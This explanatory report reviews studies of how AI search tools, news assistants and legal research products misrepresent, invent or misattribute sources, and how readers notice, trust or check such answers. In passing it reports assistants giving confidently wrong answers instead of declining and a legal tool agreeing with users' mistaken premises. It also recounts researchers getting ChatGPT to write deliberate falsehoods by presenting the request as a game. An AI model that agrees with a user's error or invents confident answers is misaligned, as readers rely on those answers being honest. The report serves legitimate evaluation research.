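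In two cases from the newspaper's report, the overview misrepresented a page that contained the answer. In one, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. In the other, it found the right tourism site but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. A third overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, and its three sources, one of them a Facebook post, disagreed with each other.

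Oumi also found that support got worse as accuracy improved. According to The Decoder, 37% of correct answers lacked full support with Gemini 2, and 56% with Gemini 3. Webb reports the same percentages, but as shares of all answers to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds. If Webb is right, about 42% and 60% of correct answers lacked full support. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from those 158 questions rather than the full set of 4,326.

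A Google spokesperson told Ortiz (2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*) that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect real searches, and that Oumi had used one AI to grade another. SimpleQA's questions are harder than usual because OpenAI kept only those that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the complaint about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid" but said outside testing was crucial.

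Wrong reference answers in SimpleQA would distort the accuracy score, but they wouldn't affect whether a cited page supports a claim. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version. The objection to the judge model is more relevant to the support figures. Oumi checked its judge, a newer version of HallOumi named HallOumi++, by hand on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. Oumi found few errors, but it sells tools for building such models.

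The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less well supported than the test results. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search produced an overview. If overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, the figure would be about 7 million. Both figures also assume that the error rate on deliberately difficult questions applies to all searches.

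### Why the rates disagree

All three teams tested the same product, but they measured different things:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Long health questions | Difficult factual questions |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point | Claim |
| Judge model | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi | HallOumi++ |
| Text compared with the unit | All pages cited in the overview | Pages cited for that statement | Passages that the links point to |
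| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction | 33% |

Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap between 11% and 53%. In the health audit, the unsupported share rose from 47.8% for the least complex questions to 53.7% for the most complex, with complexity measured by the number of grading criteria. It was about 50% for short, single-message questions. These differences are small compared with the overall gap, although even a simple HealthBench question may be harder than a search for a match result. The subject alone does not seem to explain the gap, since health did so well among the trending searches.

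The judge model matters more. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness lowers the health audit's unsupported rate by almost ten points. Nobody has had Grok and HallOumi label the same overviews, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of judge.

**What counts as a statement** may greatly affect the error rate. Xu and colleagues told their model to leave out advice, opinions and anything too vague to check. Under that rule, an instruction to keep a child awake would probably not have counted, and health answers are full of such instructions. Their model also split text very finely, taking 13 claims from one overview about the NFL Draft, with separate ones for ABC, the NFL Network and ESPN Deportes. Many easy facts like these lower the error rate even if the one fact a reader needs is wrong.

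The results of two of the tests are much closer when whole overviews are counted. The cited pages supported every claim in 42% of the overviews from trending searches. In the Oumi test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, so at least 39% were fully supported. The overviews from trending searches had about 13 claims each, and those in the Oumi test had about three.

The health audit assessed whole paragraphs, which was more lenient in one respect, because a paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support. A two-sentence paragraph with one invented sentence would therefore pass. The audit's rate might have been higher or lower with smaller units.

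Unreadable pages affected the audits' results in different ways. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the only page that supported it was one they had not read. Agnoli and colleagues excluded statements with an unreadable source unless another cited page supported them, which raises their support rate. If all 2,618 excluded statements lacked support, the uncorrected rate would fall from 47.1% to 38.8%, and if all had support, it would rise to 56.5%. Oumi avoided the problem by using only overviews for which it could find every cited passage, but these may not be typical.

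**The choice of pages** affects what each audit's result means. If a sentence links to the wrong page but another page cited in the overview supports it, Xu and colleagues would count it as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage. Oumi compared the overview only with those passages and the pages' titles and addresses, so support elsewhere on a page would not have counted. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the page, or sources that Google does not show.

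These rules measure different things. The 11% is an estimate of how often an overview makes a factual claim that none of its cited pages supports. The 43% is closer to what a reader would find after clicking the link beside a health statement. Both teams have published their data and code, so someone could apply both rules to the same overviews and count how many failures are misplaced links. Until then, a difference between the audits' rates is not evidence that Google's product has improved or got worse.

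### No readers in the data

None of these tests involved people looking up something they wanted to know, so they cannot show how many people read an unsupported claim, believed it, clicked on the source or acted on it. Xu and colleagues list these as open questions and add that trending searches may not represent all searches. They also used a new browser profile each time, so their results do not show how overviews vary with a person's search history.

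The rates give every error the same weight, so naming the wrong ticket seller for a music festival, which wastes a few minutes, counts as much as giving the wrong drug dose, which could put someone in hospital. The physicians' criteria come closer to measuring harm, but the 22.2% is the share of overviews that contained a claim the physicians had warned against, not the share of readers who were harmed. Some readers would have ignored the advice or asked a doctor.

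The tests also do not compare misrepresentation with fabrication. The Omitted label, for example, covers both invented details and true ones.

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises people to check important information by clicking the supporting links and trying other results. The audits suggest that these checks would often expose a problem with a health statement, but a fifth of the statements in the health audit were factual claims with no link.

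Finding out what happened to readers afterwards is even harder. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Google invites users to send feedback, and its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* includes advice for website owners whose content an overview has misattributed, but these reports go to Google.

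Repeating a search is unlikely to bring back the same overview. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got an overview both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. Someone who followed bad advice from an overview without saving a copy would probably be unable to show what it had said.

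## Expert reviews of news and legal answers

The audits of Google's overviews used judge models to compare statements with web pages. Journalists and lawyers can also catch errors that keep most of a source's words or numbers. In one news test, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source it cited, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events they had recorded, and the 25 came from those 29. The answer therefore implied a share of 11%, when the correct share is 86%.

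Nobody ran a judge model on that answer, and a good one might have caught the error. But when Huang and Lane tested GPT-5-mini as a detector, its genuine misses included many claims that were too broad or credited a detail to the wrong person. Specialists know to look for these errors and can tell which ones matter.

### How the broadcasters tested news answers

The weather example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC-led study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not choose them to be difficult. Some broadcasters added questions about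 local news.

The assistants were asked in each prompt to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks for the test.

In total, 271 journalists rated over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Journalists could rate a problem as minor or significant, and an inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

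| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any type | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinions or loaded wording added in the broadcaster's name | 6% of answers that used or referred to its content |

With minor issues included, 81% of the answers had a problem of some kind.

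### Altered quotations, opinions and lost context

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The BBC article it cited quoted her as saying "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". A checker that compares meanings might accept Perplexity's sentence because the meaning is similar, but quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words. The same answer contained two quotations that appear to be invented, one attributed to the union and one to the city council.

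A program could catch many altered quotations by searching the source for the exact words, but it would miss accurate quotations credited to the wrong person. For example, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", although the cited article correctly attributed the phrase to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

Assistants also turned opinions into facts. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The claim did appear in the cited source, an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but as his opinion. In other answers, assistants attributed opinions to the broadcaster that had reported them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, although SVT had only reported other people's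 criticism.

An answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Copilot gave only one of the two opposing views in an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports. Gemini reported that the United States Geological Survey had initially estimated that deaths from the Myanmar earthquake could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the agency's model had given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Every claim in such an answer may be supported, so scoring each claim separately could miss the problem.

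These ratings depend on editorial judgement, and some of the journalists had high standards. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might think NOS was taking sides. Many readers would not consider the phrase an error.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters' sets of ratings, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each set covered only about 120 answers. Differences in language and available sources probably explain some of the gap, and differences in how strictly the journalists rated may explain more. Project teams checked the ratings of significant issues, but the study gives no figure for how often two journalists would have rated the same answer the same way. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they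 want AI companies to give them more control over their content.

### Misreported sources, missing links and old news

The EBU (2025) announced in a press release that AI assistants "routinely misrepresent news content". The 45% figure covers more than misrepresentation, because it also includes answers that cited nothing and answers that accurately repeated outdated news. The 31% figure for sourcing likewise combines claims that the cited page does not support with answers that had no links and answers that named a source nobody could trace.

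The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, separates the errors more carefully:

- **Fabrication.** ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.
- **Misrepresentation.** Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
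- **Outdated information.** Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024.

The NATO answer was inaccurate even though its source supported it, so the remedy is a newer article rather than more careful reading. An answer can also be outdated and misreport its source at the same time. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and a page it cited had the correct information.

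The study's published results do not include counts for these finer types. The closest measure of misrepresentation comes from the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own content. Of these, 15% misrepresented that content through a significant inaccuracy, including errors in quotations. For example, ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited an SRF article reporting that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

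Even the 15% is only a rough measure of misreading. It includes some answers that credited a false claim to the broadcaster without linking to any article. It excludes distorted reports of other publishers' work, and any lost context or misplaced opinions that the journalists did not rate as inaccuracies.

### Gemini's sourcing

Gemini looks far worse than the other assistants in the headline results. The last column of this table, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix, shows how often each assistant seriously misreported the broadcaster's content. These figures exclude quotation errors, which the journalists recorded separately.

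| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Quotation errors, in answers with quotations | Broadcaster's content misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 12% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 13% |

The four assistants are almost the same on that measure. Gemini's high rate of sourcing problems came largely from missing or untraceable sources. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link or with a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

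In one case the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini introduced its explanation with "according to CBC News" but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The journalists found the statements in CBC's reporting only in interviews with experts.

The test may have encouraged this. The broadcasters suspect that Gemini responded to the instruction to use their sources by mentioning their names without finding their articles. People who ask a question without that instruction might see fewer false credits. Gemini produced 57% of all the significant sourcing issues in the study, and excluding Gemini lowers the rate of these issues from 31% to 18%.

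The 12% may still be too favourable to Gemini, because when an answer has no link, a journalist can't always tell whether the assistant distorted an article or never used one. Gemini also had the highest rate of quotation errors, some of which seriously misrepresented the broadcaster's work.

### Changes since the first BBC round

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024. It compared the two rounds using only its own ratings, which covered 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

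| Significant issue | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Answers with no direct link fell from 25 to one, so part of the overall improvement may have come from adding citations rather than reporting sources more faithfully.

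The conditions also changed between the rounds. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all the assistants in the second, which may hide some improvement. On the other hand, the broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The quotation figures from the two rounds are not comparable. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that in the first round 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. The 12% in the second round is a share of answers, and one answer can contain several quotations from different publishers.

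OpenAI responded to the first round in February 2025. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the second study, the company said it supported publishers by helping ChatGPT's users discover quality content through summaries, quotations and links. In the statement DW quoted, OpenAI did not dispute the error rates.

No full repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures are for assistants running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date.

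### Finding an article is a different task

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was not meant to be hard, since a Google search for each excerpt returned the original among its first three results.

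The tools often gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links or linked to copies of the article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

This test is closer to HalluHard's check on whether a reference is correct than to its check on whether the cited work supports the claim. It doesn't measure how accurately a tool reports an article's contents. A tool could name the right article but misreport what it says, or summarise the article accurately but link to a copy instead of the original.

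### How the legal study scored answers

Lawyers hold citations to a stricter standard. The cited case must exist and contain the relevant words, but it must also have decided the point in question, come from a court with authority over the matter, and still be good law.

Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research products with 202 questions between March and May 2024, and reviewers with legal expertise scored the answers by hand. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts or periods, simple facts about cases, and mistaken assumptions by the user. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not select the ones that produced errors.

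They scored each answer in two steps:

1. An answer was correct if it was true and relevant, and incorrect if it contained any false information. Otherwise it was a refusal.
2. For correct answers only, the reviewers checked the citations. An answer was grounded if valid sources supported its key claims, misgrounded if it misinterpreted a source or cited one that did not apply, and ungrounded if it gave no source for them.

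The researchers counted an answer as accurate only if it was both correct and grounded. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. "Misgrounded" is narrower than misrepresentation, because an answer that gets the law wrong by misreading a ruling counts as incorrect instead. The hallucination rates include both kinds of answer, as well as false statements that don't come from misreading a source.

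| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

Ask Practical Law AI does worse against Lexis+ AI in the last column, which is calculated from the rounded rates. It hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only a collection of practice guides, not cases and statutes. Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer.

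To check the scoring, another reviewer labelled 48 answers without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 85.4% of the answers, so the scoring was fairly consistent, but not consistent enough for small differences between tools to be meaningful.

### A ruling cited for the wrong point

One of Westlaw's errors shows that a tool can misreport a case by changing very little. According to Westlaw's answer, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 decision about the online game *Second Life*, had recognised that players had "full intellectual property protection" for anything digital they made or owned there.

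The case is real, and the decision contains almost the same words. But the judge was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game: "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". The court did not take that position. A lawyer who trusted the answer would present one party's announcement as a ruling.

Gemini made the same mistake with SVT when it credited other people's criticism to the organisation that had reported it. Legal answers can also credit one court's view to another. Westlaw wrote that the Supreme Court of Alaska had ruled out certain claims for emotional damage after a misdiagnosis. That was the trial court's view, which the Supreme Court had reversed. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues published, the answer stated the opposite of the court's decision.

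Other answers left out the most important fact in the source. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour and cited *Byrd v. State*. The governor had signed the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in *Byrd*.

Legal databases mark cases that later courts have overturned, but this safeguard can fail. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI said that the "undue burden" standard still applied to abortion cases and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case had not been overturned and carried a positive mark in the database, but the answer relied on the description in *Reynolds* of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

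Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, but Magesh and colleagues think that misreporting a real source may be more dangerous because it is harder to spot.

The researchers also compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes, and a hallucinated answer could have more than one:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
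|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong court | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or basic fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Tool agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Its reasoning errors affected about a fifth of all its answers. Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Some of these diagnoses are guesses, because the companies do not reveal exactly which text reaches the model.

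Missing citations and misreported law sometimes had the same cause. Westlaw repeatedly stated a rule from an overturned case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases marked with a warning. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also removes the link that would have shown readers the error.

### The vendors and later tests

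Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after they published their first results, which covered Ask Practical Law AI. Before the study, one of its executives said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI after the researchers had finished testing the old one. The company repeated its claim that linked legal citations were free of hallucinations, but added that its promise was "not perfection".

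The rates are from 2024 and may not apply to current products. The questions were deliberately challenging, so the rates do not show how often the products make errors in a lawyer's ordinary searches. The HalluHard results suggest that many of the same questions remained hard for newer models, but those results come from general-purpose chatbots and count individual claims rather than whole answers, so they cannot show whether legal products have improved.

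### The missing human comparison

Neither the broadcasters nor the legal researchers gave the same questions to people. The broadcasters acknowledge that all news organisations occasionally make such errors, but say they have procedures for correcting them. Without a human error rate, readers can't tell whether an assistant that seriously misreports a broadcaster in 15% of answers makes such errors more often than a reporter hurriedly summarising another outlet's story.

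Maynez and colleagues found a high rate of unsupported additions in BBC journalists' own summaries, but this is a weak substitute for a measure of how often people misreport sources. The journalists may have known the added details from their reporting, and the rate is little evidence of how often people contradict a source or change a quotation.

A fair comparison would give reporters or junior lawyers the same questions and sources, with a realistic time limit, and mix their answers with those from the AI tools before experts reviewed them. The time limit matters because journalists in the broadcasters' study said that checking a single answer could take several hours, and few people writing or reading a news summary would spend that long on it.

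## Experiments on what readers notice, trust and do

The journalists and lawyers who reviewed those answers were looking for errors, but most people who ask a chatbot a question just want the answer. A false statement misleads them only if they notice nothing wrong, trust the answer, and either don't check it or miss the error when they do. It does practical harm only if they then act on it or pass it on. Researchers have studied some of these steps, but mostly in separate experiments and with different kinds of error.

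### Noticing an error

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well people spot false statements in chatbot answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three answers to each of 54 general questions. One was a normal answer, which the researchers checked against other sources. For the "minor hallucination", the model worked small fabrications into that answer so that they would not stand out. For the "major hallucination", it added large, noticeable ones. The researchers presented the task to the model as a game because ChatGPT's training makes it resist requests for false information.

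In one example, the normal answer gave a colour as white. The minor version changed this to a "pale violet hue" and added the word "surprisingly". The major version changed it to a brilliant neon green and described the fact as a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

The 419 participants, all in the United States, each saw six answers of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer, then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Nahar and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as correct for a normal answer and 1 or 2 as correct for a false one.

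| Answer | Judged correctly | Average rating | Liked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.28% | 3.99 | 71% | 15% |
| Minor hallucination | 28.56% | 3.21 | 52% | 12% |
| Major hallucination | 52.94% | 2.43 | 34% | 11% |

Participants correctly judged 29% of the minor hallucinations, which is worse than the 40% expected from picking ratings at random. A rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss, and the average rating for minor hallucinations was only slightly above 3, so participants did not necessarily believe the other 71%.

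About half of the participants saw, beside every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. They detected 32% of the minor hallucinations and 57% of the major ones, while the other participants detected 25% and 48%. The warning did not make those who saw it significantly more suspicious of the normal answers.

Both the minor and the major hallucinations in this experiment were fabrications. The minor ones resemble misrepresentation, which often changes only a few words of a true statement, as when Westlaw reported a company's announcement as a court ruling. But the participants saw no sources, so they could judge an answer only by whether it sounded right.

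The experiment varied how far an answer strayed from the truth, not whether it misrepresented a real source or invented one. A misrepresentation can be large, as when an answer reverses a court's decision, and a fabrication can be subtle, as when an answer invents a court case with an ordinary name. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that people miss falsehoods more often when these are close to the truth. A misrepresentation that stays close to its source will therefore be hard to notice, and so will a modest invention.

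About 71% of the participants said they doubted an answer when it made claims they could not verify, while 58% mentioned logical errors and a similar share mentioned a lack of common sense. A false claim with a link to a real article looks verifiable, so readers may not doubt it for the most common reason. An invented source could have the same effect until someone tried to open it.

### Trusting an answer because it has links

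Links let readers check an answer, but they can also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Of those who saw citations, 110 got links to the top Google results for the text of the answer, and 87 got random links taken from other participants' questions.

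People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. The paper's abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results are more mixed. In the direct comparison between random links and no links, the researchers included answers with random links only if participants had inspected the links. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

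Relevance seems to matter to people who look at the links, but they would probably miss a misreported source in the kind of inspection that Ding and colleagues measured. Participants inspected a link by hovering the mouse over it, which showed the web address. Someone could tell from the address that an article about football doesn't belong beside an answer about tax, but not that a newspaper's article on tax contradicts the answer.

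The relevant links may not have supported the answers either. The system searched for them after the chatbot had written its text, and a top search result for a sentence doesn't necessarily confirm it.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. In March and April 2024, they showed each person nine search questions, mostly about public policy, with text from Google's AI Overviews. They randomly assigned people to see the text with or without links, among other variations. They measured trust by averaging five seven-point ratings of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed.

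Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects were small, though unlikely to be due to chance. They were larger among people without a college degree.

For seven of the questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or irrelevant. Each person in the group with links saw this version for three of the seven, chosen at random. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. People with links spent about six seconds longer on each question than people without, but this didn't seem to help them notice the bad ones. Even a bad link in the first answer, where people spent the most time, did not measurably reduce their trust in that answer or in the answers as a whole.

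Li and Aral left the other two questions out of this comparison because Google's original answers already misreported their sources. The overview about government policy to fight inflation included higher public spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The overview about adult vaccines cited a source as recommending a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the source gave a much wider age range.

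These were real misrepresentations, but the experiment had no corrected version of each answer for comparison, so it could not show how many people noticed them. Adding links to the inflation answer significantly raised trust in it, although one link led to an article about the opposite problem. Links made no significant difference to trust in the vaccine answer. The researchers tested the nine questions separately, so a single result like this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a link can increase people's trust in an answer even when the linked page should reduce it.

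Highlighting doubtful statements had a stronger effect on trust than adding links. Another group saw orange highlighting on statements for which Google had probably found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and some versions also highlighted supported statements in green. Trust was 0.16 points lower than for the same text without highlighting. The drop may not reflect better judgement, because people rated whole answers and could have become more suspicious of the sound parts too. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, a general warning lowered belief only in the false answers.

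Both experiments with links used answers from early 2024, and people's trust in AI search may have changed since then. Li and Aral also told participants beforehand that they might see fictitious information, which may have made them more alert to bad links than people are in everyday life.

### How often people open the sources

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. About 42% of the people who saw citations hovered over one at least once. Participants tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they inspected. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people check what they already doubt, but an unhelpful link could also have lowered the rating, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

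People click even less when browsing for their own purposes. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview. The participants clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages.

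| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The 1% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers recorded at most three cited links per overview and looked only at the next page each person visited. They also collected the search pages in April, after the browsing took place, so some overviews may have differed from those people saw.

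The gap in clicks on search results could also arise because AI Overviews appear more often for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not need to visit a website anyway. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for differences between people, but this kind of data can't show that the overviews caused it.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on the effects of AI Overviews. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the search results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. The extension sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, but so many of them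 dropped out or got around the change that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

In the main comparison, an overview would normally have appeared for about 42% of searches. For those searches, the two groups behaved very differently:

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

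The overviews therefore reduced these clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. The two groups clicked about equally often when no overview would have appeared, so the difference is unlikely to come from their habits. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so they did little to replace the lost visits.

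A click is only a rough measure of checking, though. Many of the clicks that disappeared would have come from people looking for an answer rather than checking one they already had. Search companies call a search that succeeds without a click "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one change to search rankings that increased clicks but lowered the predicted rate of good abandonment, and another that did the reverse. Fewer clicks can mean that more people found what they wanted on the search page.

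Even so, someone who reads an overview without opening its sources cannot discover that it misreports them, unless the error conflicts with something else they know or see. They might notice the error by chance if they open a search result further down the page, but the experiment shows that people open fewer of those too.

Agarwal and Sen also surveyed participants after the two weeks. People without overviews reported being about as satisfied with their searches as people with them, and finding information about as easily. More than 95% of each group hadn't noticed a change to their search pages or weren't sure, so knowing what the experiment had removed could have affected few people's answers.

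This matters for the part of the 2024 question about user experience, because people who open a dead link may report annoyance in a survey, but those who believe a false summary have no reason to be dissatisfied. The survey also did not test whether participants had obtained correct information, so equal satisfaction does not show whether overviews made people better informed, worse informed, or neither.

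### Easier to read, slower to check

How long it takes to check an answer depends on how much it rewrites the source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, arranged answers on a scale from extractive, which copy from sources, to abstractive, which rewrite and combine them. They marked five points on it. The invented article about Norby library, which lent 48,000 books in 2023 and 40,000 the year before, shows how they differ:

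| Type of answer | Example | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The passage itself | Whether it answers the question |
| Quoted | The library "lent 48,000 books in 2023" | Whether the context changes the meaning |
| Paraphrased | In 2023 the library loaned out 48,000 books, compared with 40,000 in 2022 | Whether the new wording means the same |
| Entailed | Lending rose by a fifth in 2023 | Whether the conclusion follows |
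| Abstractive | Lending rose by a fifth in 2023 at the library, which opened in 1962 | Whether the source contains the added detail at all |

Worledge and colleagues built a system for each type. They also tested Google's Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 wrote an answer without sources and another tool then added citations. Thirty-one paid annotators assessed answers to 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches, requests for simple explanations, questions that required combining facts, and requests for medical advice. The annotators rated how useful each answer seemed and judged whether the citations supported every claim in a sentence. The researchers timed them as they worked.

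Annotators rated answers as more useful the further they moved from the source's wording, by as much as 200% between the two ends of the scale. The answers also became harder to check. Paraphrasing the quotations, without removing or adding anything, increased checking time by more than 40%. Sentences from the system that added citations afterwards took about three times as long to check as quotations. This may be partly because they had about three citations each, but Gemini's sentences, with only one citation each, also took longer to check than those of the five purpose-built systems.

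People might still prefer rewritten answers, as one medical question shows. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system joined nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger and using a test strip. The entailed version gave the advice in four sentences and was easier to use, but a reader who wanted to confirm its first sentence had to compare it with three separate passages.

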